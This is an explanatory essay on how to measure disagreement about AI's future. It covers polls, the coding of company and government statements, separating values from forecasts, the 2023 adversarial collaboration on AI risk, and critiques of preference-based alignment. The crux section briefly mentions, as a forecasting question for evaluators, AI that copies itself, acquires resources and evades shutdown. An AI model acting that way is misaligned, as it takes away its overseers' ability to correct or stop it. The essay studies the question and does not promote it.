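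Many of those who replied objected to the description itself. Some feared that naming two sides would harden the division and lead people to defend a camp instead of weighing arguments. Others said they fit neither side. One wanted global coordination, along with safety work in case it failed, and thought that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop alone. Another had signed the 2023 statement and liked the 2025 demand for scientific consensus, but not the demand for public buy-in. An OpenAI employee supported thoughtful regulation but thought a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. All three would count as non-signatories, though none had argued for a race.

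Another reply proposed a third group, made up of people so unsure which strategy will work that they want both to have enough resources. A critic called this group "fake", arguing that hardly anyone who claims this position acts on it. A survey could help settle that argument by asking people where they would put money or staff and counting how many support both strategies.

Commenters also split Camp B into people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Several argued that the two groups should want the same things for now. One had not come across anyone who wanted it never built, but others quickly named examples. In the Future of Life Institute's poll that same month, 30 percent of Americans said superhuman AI should never be developed, so a view that seems rare among people who discuss AI risk every day is common among the public.

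Tegmark's Camp A combines a forecast that superintelligence is inevitable with a policy of racing to build it. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI, accept the forecast but reject the policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. They think people can't prevent it altogether but can slow it down until the world is ready.

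To test whether there are two camps, a researcher could ask the same people whether superintelligence is inevitable, whether their country should try to build it first, whether one company should stop alone, and whether safety standards should be binding. If Tegmark is right, the answers will be correlated and few people will hold mixed views. Correlation alone wouldn't establish that there are two camps. Field reported that experts cluster into two worldviews, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, after finding correlations of at least 0.25 between some of their beliefs. At 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in another (0.25²). The same correlations could appear if people were spread evenly along a line from relaxed to alarmed.

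### Reading the positions of companies and governments

Companies and governments rarely fill in questionnaires, so researchers use their speeches, laws, essays and press releases to infer what they want. They do this by coding, which means sorting passages into categories according to written rules. Political scientists have coded party manifestos sentence by sentence for decades.

Researchers first decide which documents count and whose position each one expresses. A president's remark to reporters may not be government policy, and a chief executive's essay may not bind the company. The researchers then write a codebook that lists the categories and gives a rule for each. For AI, it could have separate entries for the end state, the path, the governing arrangement and any conditions attached, such as slowing down only if rivals do. It also needs a rule for topics a document doesn't mention,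 since researchers would overstate disagreement if they counted silence as opposition and understate it if they counted silence as consent.

At least two people then code the same passages independently, and the researchers check how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 sentences as for or against slowing AI. Each marks 70 as "for", and they agree on 80 sentences. By chance they would agree on 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. That is mediocre for such a simple question and would suggest that the coding rules need rewriting.

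Finally, the researchers turn the codes into a position. One formula subtracts the number of sentences against slowing from the number for it, then divides by the total of the two, which gives a score from −1 to 1. But this measures emphasis more than the size of the proposed slowdown. A one-line promise to stop training tomorrow and a long essay in favor of a short delay would both score 1.

The table applies a small codebook to statements from the second half of 2026. The last four rows draw on remarks and announcements from the public argument that began that September over the pace of AI development.

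| Statement | Path | Arrangement | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies, July | Be able to slow down | An international effort with US support | When to slow down |
| Amodei's essay, September | Slow down | Independent auditors and global cooperation | How much slower |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September | Slow down | None | Conditions and duration |
| Trump's remarks, fall | Don't slow down | National, without China | Which guardrails |
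| Anthropic's training delay, November | Start the next model at least six weeks late | One company alone | What happens if rivals don't follow |

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They ask for the ability to slow down and leave open whether to use it, so coding the statement as "slow down" would be a mistake. The signatories also write that competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, so many of them may support a joint slowdown and oppose a unilateral one.

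The number of signatories is also difficult to interpret, because a petition doesn't record who read it and refused, and some people who agree won't sign. Tegmark had encountered this problem a year earlier, and suggested that nervous employees promise to sign if a chosen number of their colleagues did too. Researchers could use such promises to estimate how much fear reduces the count, by comparing how many people sign unconditionally with how many promise to sign on that condition.

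A coder can record from Amodei's September essay that he wants AI development to go more slowly than it does now, but the essay is vague about how much more slowly. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvements in AI models, but also that "progress will still seem fast". The "we" could mean Anthropic, the leading companies or the whole world. The training delay in November is much easier to code, because the company, action and minimum length are known. But it can't show whether Anthropic would wait longer if its competitors carried on, which is what a government negotiating a joint slowdown would most want to know.

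Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agree with Amodei on the path, so the leaders of four major AI companies now lean the same way as most Americans and a different way from the president. Under Tegmark's scheme from a year earlier, the companies counted among those who want to race because they had refused to sign the superintelligence statement. Either the leaders have changed their minds, or they want both to slow down and to stay ahead. Amodei's essay supports the second explanation, at least for him, because it argues for pacing without giving up the American lead.

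China's position is harder to code. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, from September 2026, China called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". This is a clear objection to the proposal, but it doesn't show what pace China prefers. A government could reject a slowdown because it wants to go faster, or because it suspects that the leading country wrote the terms, in which case it might accept the same slowdown on its own terms.

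Any score depends heavily on how statements are coded. The four company leaders, Trump and China make six agents and 15 pairs, and a pair counts as a conflict when one agent wants to slow down and the other doesn't. If a coder reads the Chinese objection as opposition to slowing, 8 pairs conflict and the misalignment score is 0.53. If the coder decides that China hasn't stated a preference on pace, only the 4 pairs that include Trump conflict, and the score is 0.27. Both scores give four American companies twice as much weight as the two governments that would have to agree to a treaty.

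## Do people want different things, or expect different things?

Omar's opposition to a halt could come from his values or his forecasts. Neither a poll nor a misalignment score distinguishes between the two, but a simple calculation does.

### How a policy preference combines values and forecasts

Suppose the choice is whether to build superintelligence. Give a good future with it a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. A world without superintelligence has a value *v* somewhere in between, which differs from person to person. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth on average

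(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*

Someone who wants the best average result will prefer building only if the risk, *p*, is below 1 − *v*, where *v* is the value they place on not building. A person who values not building at 0.9 will accept a risk of up to 10 percent. The values here are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

| | Chance of catastrophe | Value of building | Value of not building | Prefers |
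|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Not building |
| Omar | 0.12% | 0.9988 | 0.90 | Building |
| Lena | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Building |
| Lena's sister | 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | Not building |

Ruth and Omar have the same values but different forecasts, and either would switch sides after adopting the other's forecast. Lena and her sister share the same forecasts and could agree on every fact about AI, yet still vote differently, because Lena thinks a world without superintelligence would miss out on more than her sister does.

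Real people usually differ in both values and forecasts. The advantage of not building is *v* − (1 − *p*), or *v* + *p* − 1, so two people's advantages differ by the gap in their values plus the gap in their forecasts. If Ruth valued not building at 0.97, its advantage would be 0.17 for her, compared with about −0.10 for Omar. Of that 0.27 difference, 0.20 comes from forecasts and 0.07 from values. Omar would change sides if he adopted only Ruth's forecast, but not if he adopted only her values.

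The value a person places on a halt can also depend on a forecast. Suppose Ruth and Omar both value a world without superintelligence at 0.9 and both see a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if their own country builds it. Ruth expects a halt to hold, so she prefers it to building, by 0.9 to 0.8. Omar sees a 50 percent chance that a rival country will ignore the halt and build superintelligence with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. He therefore values the halt at (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.75 and prefers building, at 0.8. A pollster who asked them only about the danger of AI would find that they agreed, and might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about a halt because their values differed.

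### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran the main attempt to find the source of such a disagreement. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to identify what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

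Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. The organizers found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Because the organizers chose groups that disagreed, the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

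Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. All participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

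The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could state the other's best arguments well.

Even the small change in forecasts may not reflect a change in what people want. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited policy, saying that governments and the public had started to take the danger seriously. Someone who worries less because regulation is coming may want regulation as much as ever. The participants forecast the overall risk, allowing for whatever governments might do about it, but a researcher needs a forecast of the risk under a particular policy to explain a policy preference.

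Another concerned participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, which doesn't meet the definition of existential catastrophe if enough people survive. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary raised a related objection, estimating that extinction makes up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes. People have to decide which outcomes count as a catastrophe before they can forecast one, and that decision is partly a value judgment.

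But the definition doesn't account for most of the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median forecasts were 32 percent and 1 percent. One skeptic thought that chances of 1 percent and 25 percent called for the same policy, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". If that policy were a halt, and such a disaster had a value of 0, the skeptic would have to value not building at more than 0.99. The skeptic could then vote with Ruth despite having a low forecast like Omar's.

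### A thousand years instead of eighty

The groups' forecasts of the chance that AI would cause severe harm were much closer over a longer period. Severe harm meant extinction, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
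| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

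So a large part of the disagreement is about when harm will come, and how much that timing matters depends partly on people's values. Suppose two skeptics expect severe harm in about 2450. One may want to slow AI development now because they think people born then matter as much as people alive today. The other may think later generations will be better able to deal with the harm, or may care less about them. Some participants also said that AI displacing humans wouldn't necessarily be bad, so two people could expect it at the same time but disagree about whether it would be good.

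Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for forecasts and found that a very large difference in expectations can remain after weeks of discussion. They did not measure how much participants valued each outcome, so their results can't show that the two groups want the same things.

### Which facts would change people's minds?

A crux is a question whose answer is expected to change someone's view on the matter in dispute. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, each participant estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what the forecast would have to be if it didn't.

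They ranked the questions by two measures. The first, Rosenberg and colleagues' "value of information", is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer. It uses a standard way of comparing a new forecast *q* with an old forecast *p*:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If *c* is the chance that the event happens,

value of information = *c* × *D*(forecast if yes, forecast now) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(forecast if no, forecast now)

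The logarithms give more weight to changes among very small probabilities than simple subtraction would. The report's own example can be applied to Ruth, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7 percent. She would gain the most by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, and this question is worth about 2 percent of that maximum.

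Ruth's two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20 percent, because if she expected the answer to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The median concerned participant would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. That question was worth 2.4 percent of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic, who would learn most from whether the median superforecaster's estimate had risen to 5 percent or more. Some popular subjects of debate, such as whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

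The second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*). The best shared crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could plan its own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. The table shows the forecasts of a skeptic and a concerned participant, with the aliases Blake and Yael, whom Rosenberg and colleagues use as their typical case.

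| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates in the first row into a 22 percent chance. On that basis, learning whether evaluators find the abilities should remove about 5 percent of the disagreement, or roughly 1 of the 22.7 percentage points. The gap between Blake and Yael would grow if evaluators found the abilities, and would shrink only if they didn't and Yael became less worried.

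The 5 percent also depends on whose estimate of the finding's probability is right. If Yael's 31.5 percent is correct, the average gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, but if Blake's 15 percent is correct, the gap shrinks by 1.8 points on average. Nearly all of the expected agreement therefore comes from giving weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely, which Yael doesn't share.

A figure much higher than five percent would be surprising, so the low result doesn't necessarily mean failure. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, if one question could remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less to begin with. Readers also can't add up the figures for several cruxes, because participants didn't say what they would think if two or more of the events happened together.

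These conditional forecasts are also shaky. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37 percent. After about an hour, it was 17 percent, so the disasters went from raising their estimate of the overall risk to lowering it.

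Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. If the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, ten would raise their forecast of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of more dangerous systems to come, so proof of the growth wouldn't settle their disagreement.

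### What has happened since 2023

Most of the crux questions have a 2030 deadline, so nobody can record a "no" on them before then. The attack on outside computer systems that Amodei cited in September 2026 is relevant to the METR question but couldn't settle it alone, because evaluators would have to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

A forecast from the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, is easier to check. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected 2030. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems reached that standard in 2025. That was ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

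That somewhat supports the experts' judgment about the speed of progress. It is weak evidence about catastrophe, because a skeptic can accept that AI is improving quickly and still doubt that it will want to kill anyone or be able to. Participants in the 2023 project also mostly treated progress in AI's abilities as a weak crux.

### Different starting points

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. Many skeptics thought a long series of steps would all have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while many in the concerned group thought a long series of steps would all have to go right for it to survive.

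The choice of which chain of events to consider can produce almost the whole gap. Suppose extinction requires four independent things to go wrong, each with a 20 percent chance. The risk is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If survival instead requires four independent things to go right, each with a 95 percent chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. These made-up examples give results close to the two groups' final medians of 0.12 and 20 percent, and neither requires an opinion about whether extinction would be bad.

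Discussion may not remove such differences if people start from different assumptions. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree about a probability if they start from identical assumptions and all know both each other's conclusions and that everyone is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result but points out that identical starting assumptions are doubtful in practice. The skeptics and the concerned group clearly had different ones. The skeptics began from a world that usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from the many animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Field's two worldviews, which treat AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, also differ mainly in what people expect.

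A disagreement over forecasts can therefore be almost as stubborn as one over values, at least until events settle it. This also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

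### An hour that moved newcomers

People who are new to the subject change their forecasts more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superintelligence. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour.

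Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
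| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The difference between nine of 15 newcomers and none of ten experts is very unlikely to be due to chance. But only two experts (20 percent) lowered their estimates, too few to show that the event reassured experts.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already alarmed. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave 5 percent. However, those researchers were not told to assume that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. There was no control group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The study shows that one event can shift newcomers' forecasts, but not that the new forecasts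 are more accurate or that the general public would react the same way.

People also rated their agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose only from 93 to 96 percent, though strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. Someone who already puts the risk at about 50 percent hardly needs a higher estimate to call reducing it a priority. The answers don't show what these people would give up to reduce the risk, which also depends on their values.

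### Questions that would separate the two

To tell values from forecasts, a survey would need at least four questions, with "catastrophe" defined the same way throughout:

1. If companies build superintelligence under the present rules, what is the chance of a catastrophe?
2. If governments agree to a halt, what is the chance that it fails, and what is the chance of a catastrophe then?
3. Suppose the only alternative is a world that stays without superintelligence. What is the highest chance of catastrophe at which you would still want it built?
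4. Which policy do you prefer?

The third question measures values directly, because the answer is 1 − *v*. In the first table, Ruth and Omar would both answer 10 percent, so their dispute must be about forecasts. Lena would answer 10 percent and her sister 3 percent, so their values differ. The second question would reveal Omar's worry about a rival country, which might otherwise be mistaken for a difference in values.

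People may name an acceptable level of risk that justifies a policy they already support, or struggle to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one. As a check, researchers could ask a random half of the sample to suppose the risk is 1 percent and the other half to suppose it is 20 percent, then ask everyone which policy they would want. If the two halves gave similar answers, differences in forecasts would be a poor explanation for people's disagreement over policy.

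None of the studies in the table asked for everything needed.

| Study | Forecasts | Values | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Probabilities, including after near-term events | Not asked | Not asked |
| Kestin and Soares | Probability if companies are largely unimpeded | Not asked | Only whether the risk is a global priority |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Whether AI is more a risk or an opportunity | Mixed in with the forecast | Choices between proposals |
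| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Likelihood of 18 harms | Impact of the same harms | Preferred pace and who should manage the risks |

Lundgren and Tallberg found a link between seeing AI as a risk and preferring safety, but the link is ambiguous because calling something a risk can mean that harm is likely or that it would be terrible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to distinguishing these meanings, because they asked about likelihood and impact separately. But voters rated both higher than researchers did, so either difference could explain why voters were more in favor of slowing AI development. The scenarios also included no benefits, so the ratings don't measure how much risk a voter would accept in exchange for something like a cure for a disease.

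## What follows from a measured disagreement?

Suppose a survey separated values from forecasts perfectly and found that 65 percent of people wanted a halt to AI development. A legislator who votes for a halt because of that figure assumes that people will still want one next year, that their answers reflect what they value, and that a majority is entitled to decide. Better surveys can test the first two assumptions, but no survey can show that a majority is entitled to decide.

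### Do people give the same answer twice?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, taken four months apart, and 1,241 people answered both.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Correlation between a person's two answers to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | Not published |
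| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Opposed to new data centers nearby | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |

Only the rise in opposition to data centers is too large to attribute to chance. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.

A total can stay steady while many people switch sides. If a share *p* of people holds a view both times, and the correlation between their answers is *r*, then

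share who switch = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

If 60 percent favor a halt in both surveys and the correlation between people's two answers is 0.55, the share who changed sides is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 ≈ 0.22. That is more than one person in five, half of them in each direction. The share in favor would still be 60 percent, so newspapers would report no change in opinion.

Some of those people may not have changed their minds. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) distinguishes real changes of opinion from measurement error, which can come from vague questions or from answer options that don't fit the respondent's view. Annenberg's other figures suggest a fair amount of error. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, hardly higher than the correlation for their opinion of its impact. Some habits did change, though,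 because the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent.

Averaging several questions on the same subject cancels some of the error. If *k* questions are equally noisy and each has a correlation of *r*, their average has a correlation of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Five questions, each with a reliability of 0.55, would have a combined reliability of 0.86. *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* reports the same figure for 378 postgraduates in China who answered a set of questions about generative AI twice. This group was much narrower than Annenberg's, but people's general attitudes to AI may well be steadier than their answers to any single question.

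Large events can still shift a whole population's views. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in each of two surveys, one in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and one in mid-2023, after it. The share who found the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent. Gaps in opinion by education, gender and language region also widened. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, also describes a sudden change between 2022 and 2023, with little movement since.

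A legislator could therefore rely more on the steady majority that supports regulation than on the fast-growing opposition to data centers. None of these results concern a halt or a preferred future, so it is unclear how settled people's views are on either.

### What people think others want

People also have beliefs about what everyone else wants. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) asked one sample of 1,000 Americans whether they supported policies and institutions that protect future generations, and another sample of 1,000 how much support they thought these measures had. Support was widespread in both parties, but people greatly underestimated it. Telling people the real figures increased their own support.

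Law and colleagues' main result is that people underestimate public support for initiatives to help future generations. They suggest that people may see a government doing nothing and conclude that the public doesn't want it to act. They list advanced AI among the threats to future generations, but their main result is about such initiatives in general and may not carry over to AI policy. If it does, Americans might underestimate support for a halt. However, in experiments on willingness to use AI, people have underestimated how favorably others view it. If that error extends to policy, Americans might instead overestimate support for a halt.

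Pollsters could test how well people judge public opinion by asking them what share of the public wants a halt, then comparing their answers with the real share. A wrong guess could keep people from acting on their views. If Ruth wants a halt but believes nearly everyone else wants a race, she may never write to her representative, even if most of her neighbors would sign the same letter.

### Are preferences the right thing to measure?

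Even stable preferences might be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. The paper is mainly about how developers train AI systems, but most of its criticisms also apply to surveys about AI's future.

People construct preferences from reasons and values, which a preference alone doesn't reveal. Suppose a translator and a publisher both favor a law that makes AI companies ask permission before training on a book. The translator thinks using her work without asking is exploitative, while the publisher wants license fees. A poll would count them as agreeing. But if the companies offered to pay without asking permission, that would satisfy the publisher but not the translator. Philosophers call "exploitative" a thick concept because it both describes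 and condemns an action. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) argues that this descriptive content lets other people assess why someone holds a preference and whether it deserves to become a rule.

Some values may also have no common scale. Lena may be unable to rank a halt that lowers the risk of catastrophe against a race that brings cures, but a survey that forces her to choose will record an answer anyway. Researchers could test for this by adding a small benefit to one of the options. If Lena had found the two equally good, she should now prefer the one with the added benefit. If she still can't choose, she has no ranking of the two for the survey to measure.

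Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to adding preferences up, partly because people may have a reason to misreport them. In the earlier example, where Ruth, Omar and Lena scored a halt and a race from 0 to 100, the race won by 95 points to 75. If Ruth had exaggerated and given the halt 100 instead of 60, the halt would have won by 115 to 95. Another problem is that people's overall preferences can differ from their judgments about what is allowed. Omar might think it wrong for a company to build superintelligence without the public's consent, yet prefer the world in which a company does it. Whether a pollster counts him in favor or against will then depend on whether she asks what he wants or what companies may do.

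Li notes that preferences can also rest on false information or adapt to bad circumstances. For example, a translator who has given up hope that anyone will ask her permission may say that a small payment would be fine.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, which everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, but both accept principles such as patient autonomy and doing no harm. Averaging their preferences could miss these shared principles. This approach looks promising for a hospital assistant but is harder to apply to a halt on superintelligence, because there is no established profession whose standards could guide the negotiation, and one decision would bind everybody.

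Someone also has to decide who takes part in a negotiation. Li warns that negotiation could worsen inequality because it works best for communities that already have the means to organize. A survey can include people who would never get to a meeting. It can also show negotiators which terms each side would accept, and make it harder for a company or government to falsely claim public support. Many economists treat satisfied preferences as a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that people's lives are going well. Modhvadia, who worked on a British survey of attitudes to AI, told Communications of the ACM that a clear understanding of what people think supports the legitimacy of AI development.

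The critique is therefore a good reason not to treat preferences as decisive, but it gives little reason to stop measuring them. Surveys could partly address the critique by asking people why they chose an option.

### Aligned enough, for whom?

The choice of whom to survey can decide the result. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people should ask whether an AI system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost" instead of whether it is aligned.

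LaCroix starts from an economic theory of delegation, in which a principal, such as a company's owner, gives a job to an agent, such as a manager. The manager may have other aims, or know things the owner doesn't. When the agent is an AI system, its objective may be a poor stand-in for the real goal, people may be unable to check what it is doing, or the people it is meant to serve may want different things.

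All of these problems can occur in predictive policing. A system meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have patrolled. It sends more officers to the same neighborhoods, and the extra arrests make those neighborhoods look even more dangerous. The police department may be satisfied with the system even though it harms residents, who can't inspect or correct it. LaCroix treats power over AI as largely a matter of who controls information.

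LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when goals are complex, because anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between a goal and its stand-in could use it to build a better stand-in. That seems too strong, since a survey of residents could show that the policing system was failing them without being precise enough to train a replacement.

But a single score for the whole city could easily fail to reflect the problem, because it depends on how much each person counts. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, 20 of whom run its AI companies, and everyone except those 20 wants a pause. With equal weights, the misalignment score is only 0.04, and it would fall to 0 if the 20 changed their minds. Yet the companies won't pause unless the government steps in. If instead the 20 want a pause but 300 of the others don't, the score is about ten times higher, at 0.42, even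 though the companies will pause.

A researcher could instead make some people more likely to be drawn than others. The table uses the earlier case in which only the 20 oppose a pause, with made-up figures for stake and power.

| Chance of being drawn | Combined share of the 20 | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 2% | 0.04 |
| By stake, if each of the 20 has five times as much at stake as anyone else | 9% | 0.17 |
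| By power, if the 20 have 90 percent of the control | 90% | 0.18 |

Weighting by stake and weighting by power give almost the same score, although the 20 are a small minority by stake and dominant by power. The score depends on how uneven the split is, not on which side is larger, so a researcher who weights by power also needs to report who has that power.

Equal weights fit the democratic idea that nobody's view should count for more than anyone else's. Weighting people by their stake in a decision is appealing when it mostly affects a few people, such as translators. But stakes depend on forecasts. Someone who thinks a pause would mainly cost companies money will assign the largest stakes to the companies' owners, while someone who thinks a race could kill everyone will assign everyone about the same stake, which results in roughly equal weights. Many of the people with something at stake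 haven't been born yet, so no survey can sample them. Law and colleagues note that Hungary, Israel and Wales have set up bodies to represent future citizens.

Weighting people's preferences by their power is useful for predicting what will happen. Using the same weights to decide what should happen would reward people for already being in control. LaCroix instead wants the people AI affects to have more influence.

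### From a majority to a mandate

Campaigners often cite polls as a reason for politicians to act. *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, says the public is ahead of its representatives on AI safety legislation. It cites a survey that found Americans wary of AI and ambivalent about its benefits and risks, but this doesn't show that they want a particular law.

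There is still a good democratic case for listening to majorities. People who have to live with a decision should have a say in it, and a few companies are now making decisions that affect nearly everyone. If a large majority wants something for years and the government does something else, the government at least owes people an explanation.

Most Americans, across party lines, want more AI regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. But in the spring survey, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent weren't sure. Brookings' *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* describes the same pattern, with overwhelming support for managing AI carefully but no agreement on how to regulate particular uses. A legislator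 can fairly claim public support for doing more, but needs other arguments for a specific bill.

Critics can reply that many of these people know little about AI. In the summer survey, 24 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. But ignorance doesn't seem to explain the majority, because most heavy users of AI also said the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 63 percent among heavy users, 91 percent of whom had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 71 percent among people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI doesn't make someone an expert in policy, but people can judge what they want without knowing how a model works, much as a patient can decide how much risk to accept without knowing how to operate.

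Voters may also get their views from the politicians who later cite those views. According to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, party affiliation tends to predict where Americans stand on regulating technology, and voters tend to adopt their leaders' positions. A president could then help create a majority and claim a mandate from it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyzes attitudes to the European Union's rules, found that support depended largely on whether people thought current policy was adequate, and less directly on ideology. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans suggests that party matters in the United States, but the majority in both parties means it can't be the whole explanation.

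Majorities can also be unfair to minorities. Suppose 96 percent of a city supports the predictive policing system, but the only people it burdens, the 4 percent who live in the heavily patrolled neighborhoods, all oppose it. The misalignment score is 0.08, which looks like near-consensus, but the residents' claim to fair treatment is no weaker because there are few of them.

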